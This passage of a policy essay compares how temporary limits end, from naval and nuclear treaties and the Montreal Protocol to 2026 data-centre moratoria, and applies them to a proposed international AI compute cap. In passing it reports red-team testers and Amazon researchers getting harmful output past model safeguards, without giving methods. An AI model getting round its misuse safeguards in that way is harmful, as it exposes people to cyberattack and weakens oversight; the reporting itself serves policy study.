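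The treaty also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, but not that of other warships. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a country could build as many as it wanted. All five navies built cruisers up to that size, much as textile exporters later switched from cotton to polyester. Eight years passed before a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also extended the pause on battleships to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept the new caps, which therefore covered only three of the five countries.

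The 1922 treaty was to run until 31 December 1936 and continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice, which would end it for everyone. To end it on that date, a member had to give notice by the end of 1934, and Japan did so on 29 December. Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish the fixed ratios between navies and that the other members had refused its request to give notice jointly. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934), the U.S. secretary of state, expressed regret but conceded that any nation may decline to renew a treaty.

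Japan objected mainly to its share, which had not changed since 1922. The coffee agreements survived similar complaints for a time because members renegotiated the shares. An AI agreement that gave one country a permanently larger allowance of chips could face the same objection, even if everyone still agreed the danger was real.

The two years' notice gave the other members time to negotiate. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in 1936 that kept limits on the size of individual ships but dropped the limits on total tonnage. The notice period also gave every member time to prepare for the end of the old limits. The Spectator's *The Denounced Treaty* (1935) predicted that the United States would build up to its full allowance before the treaty ended. Congress had authorised this in March 1934, before Japan gave notice. Japan's naval staff had asked for designs for a new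 class of battleship in October 1934. The treaty had limited battleships to 35,000 tons, and the first ship of the new class, the *Yamato*, displaced about 64,000.

### The nuclear test pause of 1958 to 1961

In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for a year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, if the Soviet Union did the same. He also offered to renew the pause each year if the talks made progress on inspection and disarmament. The United States rushed through 37 tests in the seven weeks before the talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested twice in early November and then stopped too. Britain, the only other nuclear power at the time, also took part in the pause.

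The pause outlasted its formal terms. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any test in advance. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless a Western country did. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still did not resume testing.

At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it tested a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever produced. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so it must have started preparing while the pause was still in force. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test. President Kennedy said the following March that his country should never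 again offer a pause without inspection.

This pause ended because one side left when it was ready, not because of a deadline or a review. Being able to detect a large explosion did not help other countries see the preparations for one. An AI pause would have the same weakness if inspectors could detect a large training run only once it had started, since by then the country would already have the chips, data and staff in place.

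In 1963, the three countries followed the pause with a treaty that had no end date and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests largely because they couldn't agree on how to inspect for them.

### SALT I and New START

The Interim Agreement of 1972, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines. It was to last five years unless a fuller treaty replaced it sooner.

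The freeze did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States was already deploying land-based missiles with three warheads and submarine missiles with about ten, and the Soviet Union deployed its own versions in the mid-1970s. The number of warheads therefore rose steeply while both countries complied with the freeze. A cap on training compute can weaken in a similar way as developers get more capability out of each FLOP.

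The agreement expired on 3 October 1977, shortly after both governments announced that they would keep to its limits while they negotiated a successor. They signed the successor, SALT II, in 1979. The United States never ratified it, but both countries broadly respected its limits until November 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded one of them.

Informal restraint lasted nine years after the formal end date, much longer than the test pause. Each country could count the other's launchers by satellite, and neither could gain much by building a few hundred more when it could add warheads instead. An expired AI cap might still have some effect under similar conditions, but a cap that companies can comply with so easily may not be restricting them much.

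New START, the most recent treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and set up inspections and regular data exchanges. It was to last ten years, and the two governments could extend it by up to five.

The United States and Russia nearly let New START lapse in 2021. The first Trump administration had failed to agree on an extension with Russia, and President Biden took office 16 days before the treaty was due to expire. They extended it for the full five years with two days to spare. If the treaty had taken effect three weeks earlier, it would probably have lapsed under Trump. As with the American tax cuts, the end date mattered because it determined who would be in office to decide on an extension.

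Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. It stopped exchanging data and refused inspections, but said it would respect the numerical limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe those limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal arrangement between the two governments. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension, and Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

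No treaty limiting the long-range missiles of both of the largest nuclear powers was in force between October 1977 and December 1994, when the first START treaty took effect, although the present lack of legal limits is often described as the first since 1972. Both countries continued to show restraint for much of that earlier period, which is some reason to hope that they can do so again. But they were negotiating a successor treaty when that period began, and they were not doing so at the start of the present one.

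### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best example of reviewed renewal. It has no end date, but its members must reassess the limits at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientists and technical experts.

The Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to cooperate on research but set no binding limits. Under the protocol, agreed in 1987, industrial countries were to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Scientists soon found the damage to the ozone layer was worse than the negotiators had assumed. In 1990, the members decided to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

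They could move this quickly because the protocol distinguishes adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes the limit on a chemical that the protocol already covers. Members try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the industrial countries voting and most of the developing ones. The new limit binds every member six months after formal notification, without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members agreed in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate, and the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

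The reviews have mostly tightened the limits, but they have also allowed exceptions. Members let companies keep using CFCs in asthma inhalers until substitutes were ready, and let some farmers keep using the pesticide methyl bromide. They had to approve the quantities regularly, on the advice of technical experts, and could grant or refuse a particular use depending on the evidence. The exemptions shrank as alternatives improved. By 2022, the scientific panel expected the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level by about 2066.

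In an AI agreement, lowering a compute cap could count as an adjustment, while extending the agreement to the compute used to run models would be an amendment. Negotiators would therefore need to choose carefully which activities to include at the start. The naval powers could have capped cruisers more quickly if the 1922 treaty had covered total cruiser tonnage and allowed later adjustments.

The Montreal Protocol's timetable would be too slow for a compute cap. If methods improve tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10,000 between assessments four years apart, and by another factor of about three in the six months before an adjustment takes effect. Even if methods improved only threefold a year, it would fall 81-fold in four years. An AI cap would need a review at least once a year, and new limits would have to take effect within weeks.

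Ozone depletion was also easier to review. Scientists could measure the ozone layer directly, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for the products they gave up. AI companies could sell smaller or safer models, but if customers mainly want the capability that makes a model dangerous, there may be no safe substitute.

### Finke's conditions for relaxing an AI cap

Finke asks how governments should decide when to relax an international compute cap. The paper surveys eight cases, including the Washington treaty, the START treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the ozone agreements. None of them defines a success condition that would allow the treaty to end. They mostly explain how a country can withdraw. Of the cases described so far, the whaling commission's scientific test for safe catches comes closest to a success criterion, but members never used it.

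Several of Finke's dates are wrong. Finke writes that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan did so less than 13 years after signing the Washington treaty. Finke also gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty a six-month notice period instead of three months, and puts New START's extension a month before expiry instead of two days. The first mistake matters most for the argument, because it makes a treaty that ended on the earliest possible date appear to have lasted more than two decades.

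Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the cap by four standards:

- Accuracy: the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether it has been met.
- Preservation of sovereignty: countries keep enough control to be willing to join and comply.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

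Finke ranks accuracy as the most important standard, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. For this ranking, Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from AI. The table gives Finke's grades for each standard, in order of importance.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
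|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| A new body writes the conditions later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

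The high grade for the precedent of fixed time limits is debatable. Both sides kept to SALT I's limits after they expired, and New START was extended once. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent in 1995, when its initial 25-year term ended. But Japan ended the Washington treaty as soon as it could, and New START eventually lapsed without a replacement.

Only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy. By preparedness, Finke means both research that makes AI safer and society's ability to cope with its effects. Many supporters of a halt want something similar. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely.

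Preparedness is difficult to turn into a test. Governments could ask a council of experts whether lifting the cap would substantially raise the risk of human extinction over the next 25 years. But a government that cared more about unemployment than the experts do, or accepted more risk, would have to follow a judgment it disagreed with, which makes it less likely to sign.

Governments could instead ask for a specific technical result, such as a capable model that no tester can provoke into giving harmful answers. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had used the first result as its condition, governments might have relaxed the cap less than a week before learning that the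 protection could fail.

Counting incidents has a different problem. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. That number could rise because more people use AI, even if each system became safer. It could also fall because the cap was working, in which case it would be little help in predicting what would happen without the cap.

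### Finke's recommendation and its default

Under the five-year agreement that Finke recommends, outlined earlier, a new organisation would propose the conditions later. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, the agreement would end unless they extended it for two years.

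The idea comes from the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals at first because governments did not yet know which limits they needed. Finke reverses the order, setting limits first and the conditions for lifting them later. This gives governments time to learn and to watch how safety research progresses under the cap. But under this plan, a government that blocks agreement removes a limit already in force, whereas blocking the Montreal Protocol in 1987 would have left the world without a limit on CFCs.

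If talks fail, the plan therefore falls back on a fixed time limit, which Finke rates low on accuracy, the most important standard. The country that cares least about the cap also gains bargaining power, as the lenient lawmaker did in the earlier example of a cap that expires to zero. It can demand weak conditions for its consent because the others would prefer a weak cap to none.

The number of signatories makes this worse. Finke assumes that China and all 32 NATO members join. If each country independently had a 98 percent chance of accepting the proposed conditions, the chance that all 33 would accept would be only about 51 percent. Small countries would often follow the United States or China, so the true chance might be higher. But a single country can still hold out for something unrelated, as Turkey and Hungary did when they delayed Sweden's entry into NATO until 2024.

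Finke acknowledges the problem and suggests that a subset of the signatories could decide. MIRI's draft treaty similarly gives its main decisions to a small executive council, initially the United States and China. This makes decisions faster, but either country could still block them if the council required both to agree. The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds rule prevents any single country from vetoing a decision, but a great power outvoted under an AI treaty might leave it.

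If the cap continued by default, it would not lapse when governments failed to agree on renewal, but the strictest country could keep it in place after the danger had passed, much as opponents of whaling have done. Governments that foresaw this might refuse to sign. Koremenos's findings suggest that an end date is useful because it reassures them.

A default between these two extremes could work better. If the members failed to agree, the cap could rise tenfold each year instead of disappearing at once. A country that wanted to lift the cap would still eventually succeed, but the others would have time to respond, and each increase would provide evidence about the next. Finke envisages gradual increases when the members agree that conditions have improved, and the same steps could apply when they don't agree.

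Five years is also a long time for a fixed cap to stay effective, because better methods reduce the compute a given capability needs. To hold back a capability for five years, the cap must start 243 times below the compute that capability needs at the outset if methods improve threefold a year, and 100,000 times below if they improve tenfold. Finke's recommendation includes a way to relax the cap but no way to tighten it. Without something like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, the cap might lose its effect before the new organisation had finished writing the conditions for lifting it.

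### Four months' notice

Finke would let a country withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to match the signatories. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period could leave the signatories unable to respond before the outsider was ready.

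Four months' notice is shorter than the usual six or twelve months, and shorter than about 72 percent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements. It also departs from the pattern Koremenos and Nau found, in which governments choose longer notice where cheating is tempting. A short period protects signatories against an outsider but makes it easier for a member to prepare quietly and then leave. The Washington treaty's two years' notice gave the remaining members time to negotiate a replacement, which four months would hardly allow.

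A clause that allows withdrawal only after "extraordinary" events would probably not restrain anyone. In December 2001, the United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences since 1972, citing the threat from terrorists and hostile states. North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Many governments still dispute that its withdrawal was valid, but it built nuclear weapons anyway. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI.

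### Preparing for the end date

Companies could prepare for the end of a cap without breaking it by buying chips, building data centres, collecting training data and testing new methods on small models. If compute grew as fast as in Gan's model and methods improved threefold a year, the combined effect after five years would be equivalent to about a 250,000-fold increase in compute. By comparison, the *Yamato* was less than twice the size that the naval treaty allowed.

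A company that thinks governments will probably renew the cap has less reason to buy chips it may not be able to use for training. But unlike battleships, which have few other uses, those chips can also be used to serve customers in the meantime, so preparing for the cap to expire may cost the company very little.

Finke accepts that governments might have to restrict such preparations and that this would make the agreement harder to enforce. A ban on buying chips would deprive customers of services, and preparation for a forbidden training run is hard to distinguish from ordinary business. Inspectors could more easily watch for large clusters with the fast connections that training needs, or require companies to report any plans for runs above the cap before the cap expires.

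A gradual default would also make preparation less rewarding. If the cap rose tenfold each year after talks failed, a company with enough chips for a run 1,000 times larger than the old cap would have to wait three years to use them all in one run. This would work only if inspections continued after talks failed. Under New START, inspections stopped years before the limits expired, and each side had to rely more on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was complying.

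## Moratoria on data centres

By the autumn of 2026, hundreds of American cities and counties had paused or restricted data centre construction. No treaty limits the compute available for AI, and these moratoria, along with a few older ones in Asia and Europe, are the closest anyone has come to a temporary limit on compute. Some have already ended, so we can see what replaced them.

### What the moratoria restrict

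A data-centre moratorium usually stops a local government from accepting applications or issuing permits for new buildings. Sometimes a grid operator refuses new electricity connections instead. Existing data centres keep running, so a moratorium limits only future compute in one place, and only if somebody would otherwise have built there.

Most of these governments were worried about power, water and cost rather than the dangers of AI. Governor Kathy Hochul cited utility bills and natural resources when New York adopted its moratorium (Reuters, *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). Korolov calls energy costs the top issue and cites a forecast that data centres will raise average electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by 2030 (*Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, 2026). Senator Sanders's federal bill is an exception, as it aims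 to protect the public from "the dangers of artificial intelligence" (WilmerHale, *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*).

These motives affect how the moratoria end. A county that stopped construction over water use can resume once it has rules on water, even if AI models have become more dangerous. The county also hasn't failed if its moratorium makes no difference to AI development, because it wasn't trying to slow AI down.

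### Singapore, Amsterdam and Dublin

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 without publishing an end date. Data centres used about 7 percent of the country's electricity in 2020. When the government ended the pause in 2022, it made companies compete for a fixed amount of capacity instead of going back to approving projects as they came. Companies had to show that their data centres would be efficient and would benefit the economy.

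In July 2023, Singapore provisionally awarded about 80 megawatts of data centre capacity to four of more than 20 applicants. The winners were Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Equinix and Microsoft already had data centres there. Roughly 1,400 megawatts were already in operation, so the awards brought existing operators little new competition. Singapore has since offered more capacity in a second round.

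In July 2019, Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer paused new data centres for a year because the buildings were using up scarce land and grid capacity. The pause ended on time. Amsterdam then allowed new data centres only in certain districts, with efficiency standards and a cap on the electrical capacity they could use by 2030. This helped companies that already had sites in those districts, such as Equinix and Digital Realty at Amsterdam Science Park. The city later stopped accepting new projects again because the grid lacked capacity, but let approved ones continue.

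In February 2022, the Dutch national government also paused the very largest data centres for nine months. It later banned them everywhere except in two northern municipalities.

By early 2022, the Irish grid operator, EirGrid, was turning away new data centres in the Dublin area and expected to do so until 2028, although nobody had formally declared a moratorium. Companies that had already signed connection agreements could keep building. In 2024, the local council refused Google permission for another data centre, partly because the grid lacked the capacity for it.

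Ireland's energy regulator replaced these refusals with conditions in December 2025, more than two years before EirGrid's date. New data centres must now provide generators or batteries that can match their demand. After a six-year transition, they must also cover 80 percent of their yearly consumption with additional Irish renewable power. Large companies will probably get most of the new connections, because few small ones can afford the generators or batteries.

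Construction resumed in all three places, but under rules that stayed in force after the pause ended. The electricity shortage that was the reason for those rules also continued, so their persistence may not be evidence of a ratchet.

### New York

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centres expected to draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Hochul did not sign it. On 14 July she instead issued an executive order that set the threshold at 50 megawatts and made New York the first state with a moratorium. Maine's legislature had passed a similar freeze earlier that year, but the governor vetoed it in April.

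The order stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits, except for applications it had already judged complete. Officials are studying how data centres affect energy, water and air, and drafting guidance for towns that negotiate with developers over jobs and local investment. The order lasts a year, but the governor's office told Reuters that the ban would end once the state's standards were final. If the standards aren't ready within the year, Hochul will have to choose between letting construction resume without them and extending the order.

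The moratorium had about seven months left in December. Reuters reports that expensive land and tight power supplies had already kept most developers away from New York, so the moratorium has probably held back little compute so far. A state with few data centres to lose also loses less by adopting a moratorium than a state like Texas would.

### Texas

Texas is the largest American market for data centres. On 3 August 2026, the state began an audit of projects waiting to connect to the grid. Many developers avoid the wait by building gas plants on site, which need air permits. On 21 September, Governor Greg Abbott blocked that option too by freezing data-centre permits at the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality.

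An automated system kept issuing construction permits for the first month of the freeze, according to Hawking (2026) in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*. The state then suspended the permits that 17 data centres had received through the system.

Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a stricter moratorium and predicted that Abbott would lift the existing one right after the vote. The commission resumed issuing permits in mid-November on instructions from Abbott's office, about eight weeks after the freeze began. One of the first went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project with its own 750-megawatt gas plant.

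The grid operator had planned to file its audit report on 10 December. Abbott's office reportedly declared the investigation complete in November, but Hawking could not establish what it found. Unless the findings are published and support the decision, this was not a reviewed ending. The timing suggests the election influenced the decision more than the audit did.

Developers have until Hinojosa takes office in January to get permits. The United States had a similar window before the 1958 pause in nuclear testing, and hurried to test weapons before the pause began. If enough projects get permits in time, the new moratorium will restrict developers much less than its terms suggest.

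Hinojosa wants that moratorium to last until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. The regular session runs from 12 January to 31 May 2027, and Republicans hold the state Senate by 19 seats to 12, so the two parties will have to agree. The next regular session is in 2029, so if the parties fail to agree, the moratorium could continue for years without a vote to extend it, unless the governor lifts it or calls a special session.

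### Cities and counties that extended their pauses

Most local moratoria have end dates, and many councils have moved them. Charlotte, North Carolina, adopted a moratorium in June 2026. On 26 October, its council voted unanimously to extend it to 18 October 2027 (Alex, 2026, *Charlotte Extends Data Center Moratorium Until 2027*). The moratorium covers new applications and exempts projects approved before June. One council member pointed out that about 5.5 million square feet of very large data centres were already on the way.

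Charlotte's council wants more time to study power, water, noise and land use, and could end its pause on new data centres early if it agrees on new rules. But it is waiting mainly for the state to act, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). State law may limit how far the city can change its zoning. The city could therefore finish its studies and still extend the pause again.

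San Francisco has also extended its pause into autumn 2027. Lexington, Kentucky, voted 11–0 to extend its moratorium through October 2027, according to LEX 18's *Lexington's data center moratorium extended through Oct. 2027* (2026). Lake County, Florida, extended its moratorium through June 2027 to allow more time to write rules, according to WFTV's *Lake County extends data center moratorium through June 2027* (2026). Baltimore County added a year in September. Cherokee County, Georgia, still had no ordinance on data centres when it more than doubled the length of its pause, according to WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026).

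Officials mostly granted these extensions because they had not finished their rules, not because a review had found that the danger persisted. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a moratorium works only if people use the time to gather data and make the industry more transparent. By that standard, a second year is worthwhile only if the council does more with it than it did with the first few months.

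The lopsided votes also suggest that the end dates put little pressure on councils, since nobody in Charlotte, Lexington or Cherokee County voted to let the pause lapse. In one survey that Korolov cites, 71 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their own area. A compute cap may have no such support, because training runs directly affect few people where they live.

### Pauses that ended

Nashville let its moratorium expire on 1 December 2026. Developers can now apply under stricter zoning rules passed in July, according to Focal News' *Nashville's Data Center Moratorium Ends Dec. 1* (2026). Community groups wanted an extension because they worried about enforcement and the environment, but the stricter rules were already in place.

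The 180-day moratorium in Coweta County, near Atlanta, expired on 3 November 2025, six weeks before the county adopted a permanent ordinance. In April 2026, commissioners voted 3 to 2 to rezone 829 acres for a data centre project of about 900 megawatts, subject to 17 conditions, according to *Georgia Moratoria*.

Groton, Connecticut, by contrast, paused data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year, then permanently banned those larger than 12,500 square feet, according to AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. The ban is looser than the pause, but it still excludes any large AI data centre.

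Lawsuits can end a moratorium sooner. Hill County, Texas, withdrew its moratorium after two weeks, when a developer sued for $100 million. Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no power over zoning. The commissioners adopted a checklist for developers instead, and the company dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees.

In Chatham County, North Carolina, another developer says it spent more than $11 million on a 750-megawatt project after the county had confirmed in a permit that the zoning allowed it. The company argues that the moratorium can't take away its right to proceed. Such claims encourage governments to exempt approved projects, which limits what a moratorium can stop.

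### Three delayed projects

In an October 2026 update, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that more than 300 local moratoria were likely to delay only three projects, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027, a rate at which adding 2.3 gigawatts would take about three weeks.

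The original study, published in September by the analyst Maya Barkin, examined each planned project in places with restrictions. It counted a project as delayed only if the moratorium covered its site, it still needed the kind of permit that officials had stopped issuing, and it needed that permit before the pause ended. Most projects did not meet all three conditions. Barkin estimated that only 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts planned in restricted areas faced a delay (cited in Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). In October the figure was 2.3 of 21 gigawatts, so the delayed share rose from about 7 to 11 percent in a month.

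Auditing individual projects is a better method than counting moratoria, because many moratoria cover places where nobody planned to build. But SemiAnalysis sells its project data to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check its judgments about each project. The estimate also leaves out the Texas permit freeze, and an audit of this kind can't detect data centres that developers never proposed because they expected a ban.

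Korolov cites a more dramatic figure from Data Center Watch, which counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That count is not limited to moratoria, and it can include projects that were delayed only briefly. The two results are compatible if ordinary local opposition stops far more projects than formal pauses do.

SemiAnalysis itself became less optimistic in November. According to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026), the firm now expects delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American capacity due between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and expects regulatory setbacks to reduce the 2028 total further. The article does not say how much of this is due to moratoria. It attributes the lower spending forecast mainly to slower revenue growth at AI companies and scarcer financing.

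Any effect of moratoria adopted in 2026 would appear mainly after 2027, because large data centres take a long time to build. Barkin and colleagues found that three-quarters of the capacity due in the 20 largest states in 2027 was already under construction, while most of the 62 gigawatts they expected the country to add in 2028 was not yet under construction.

The November elections made that later capacity less certain. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. Those states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, or 41 percent of the national total, according to Thomas (2026, *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*), and more than half of it is in Texas. Many of the planned data centres would never have been built anyway, so the figure is an upper limit on what the pauses could delay.

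### Whether building moved elsewhere

The clearest sign of relocation is in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. It had about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2021. By 2024, it had more than a gigawatt in operation, under construction or planned. Johor had cheap land and power, and demand was rising across the region, so some of this growth would have happened without Singapore's pause. But companies that wanted to serve Singapore had few other places to build nearby.

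The AI Now Institute warns that American developers may respond to a local ban by moving to a neighbouring district with weaker rules, and sees this as a reason for states to act. This is plausible, particularly for data centres that train models, since they don't need to be near customers. But nobody seems to have measured it. A good study would compare data centre applications in counties that border a moratorium with those in similar counties further away, before and after the moratorium began. SemiAnalysis's audit suggests that few existing projects needed to move.

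Some building may also move to existing sites. In September, Anne Arundel County, Maryland, adopted a 15-month moratorium that exempts expansions of existing facilities (Gellman, 2026, *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*). The exemption favours companies that already have a data centre in the county, much as free import quotas favoured existing suppliers.

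If a project moves to the next county, the first county has solved its problem with noise or water, but the supply of compute is unchanged. A moratorium meant to slow AI would therefore have to cover a much larger area. Even a national moratorium could push construction abroad, as Singapore's apparently did, unless the country also restricted chip exports.

### The cases compared

The table applies the four questions from the beginning to each case, as things stood in early December 2026.

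| Case | In force after its first end date? | Did it restrain anyone? | Who reviewed it, and on what evidence? | What remained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2019–2022 | No date set | Yes | Government, on energy use | Competition for limited capacity |
| Amsterdam, 2019–2020 | No | Yes, new projects | City, on land and the grid | Permitted districts and a capacity ceiling |
| Dublin, about 2022–2025 | No, replaced before 2028 | Yes, projects without a grid contract | Energy regulator, on the grid | Duty to provide power |
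| New York | Due to end July 2027 | Probably few | State study under way | Still in force |
| Texas permit freeze | No date set | Yes, for about eight weeks | Grid audit, findings unclear | Plan for a new moratorium |
| Charlotte | Extended to October 2027 | New applicants | Council, studies unfinished | Still in force |
| San Francisco, Lexington, Lake County, Baltimore County | Extended into 2027 | Not measured | Local officials, evidence unclear | Still in force |
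| Nashville | No | Not measured | Council, evidence unclear | Stricter zoning |
| Coweta County | No | Not measured | County, evidence unclear | Permanent ordinance |
| Groton | Unclear | Not measured | Town, evidence unclear | Permanent size limit |
| Hill County | No, withdrawn after two weeks | Hardly anyone | Commissioners, facing a lawsuit | Checklist for developers |

Few of the pauses that ended left things unchanged. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises developers, tells its clients that the rules a government writes during a pause may matter more than the pause itself. For AI, that would make a moratorium most useful as a way to get permanent safety rules, provided somebody writes them in time, and much less useful as a way to hold back compute.

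### How many have yet to end

Nobody has an exact count of moratoria, because each tracker defines them differently. *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble*, from the newsletter Interconnected, lists 55 active moratoria in April 2026 and 183 in August. Adhikari's *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026) searched local government meeting records and counted 632 places that had paused construction by September. The news site Heatmap's total of more than 530, cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, also includes laws that restrict data centres without pausing them.

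Well over a hundred moratoria, and perhaps several hundred, have therefore not yet reached their end date. According to *Tracking the Bipartisan Punching Bag*, most of those on Interconnected's list in April were one-year pauses, and only three were permanent bans. If the later ones are similar, most will expire or come up for extension during 2027.

The moratoria that have already ended are a poor guide to the rest. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) lists 222 local moratoria up to April 2026 on data centres, solar and wind farms, batteries and cryptocurrency mining. Of the 198 that governments had adopted, 50 had expired or been replaced or withdrawn. Those 50 include only pauses that were short, began early or ran into trouble. The one-year pauses that councils adopted in the summer of 2026, and have begun to extend, could turn out quite differently.

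## Government limits on releasing AI models

When a government limits the release of a finished AI model, it may take away something people already use, so customers notice at once and the developer has a strong reason to negotiate. A data centre moratorium instead holds back models that nobody has trained yet. Italy imposed a release limit in 2023, and the United States did so in 2026. Both limits ended within weeks, although neither had a set end date.

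### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training models on it, and did not check the ages of ChatGPT's users. ChatGPT also sometimes made false statements about real people. In response, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

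On 11 April, the Garante said it would suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of demands by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data and ask users their age. It also had to let people object to the use of their data and request the correction or deletion of false statements, even if they had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI had until September to introduce a full system for verifying ages. It published a new privacy notice, added an age question and an objection form, and restored the service on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it.

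The limit ended quickly partly because a company could meet these demands in a few weeks. Whether OpenAI had been entitled to train on people's data was a much harder question, which the Garante investigated for another 20 months. In December 2024, it announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period, and a Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 while considering the appeal. If the Garante had kept ChatGPT offline until it decided the whole case, the four-week limit would have lasted more than a year and a half.

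The block was also easy to evade. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions. They also estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. But a later version of the study, with more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced ones produced more, so the effect on work is uncertain. The evidence of evasion matters more for other deployment limits, because a single country can rarely keep its residents from using a service that remains available everywhere else.

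### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. The U.S. government acted three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

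On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality as they used the models, so it withdrew both for everyone.

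The controls restrained far more people than their wording suggested, unlike most data centre moratoria. A government that limits only some users of a model needs to know whether the company can tell those users apart from the rest.

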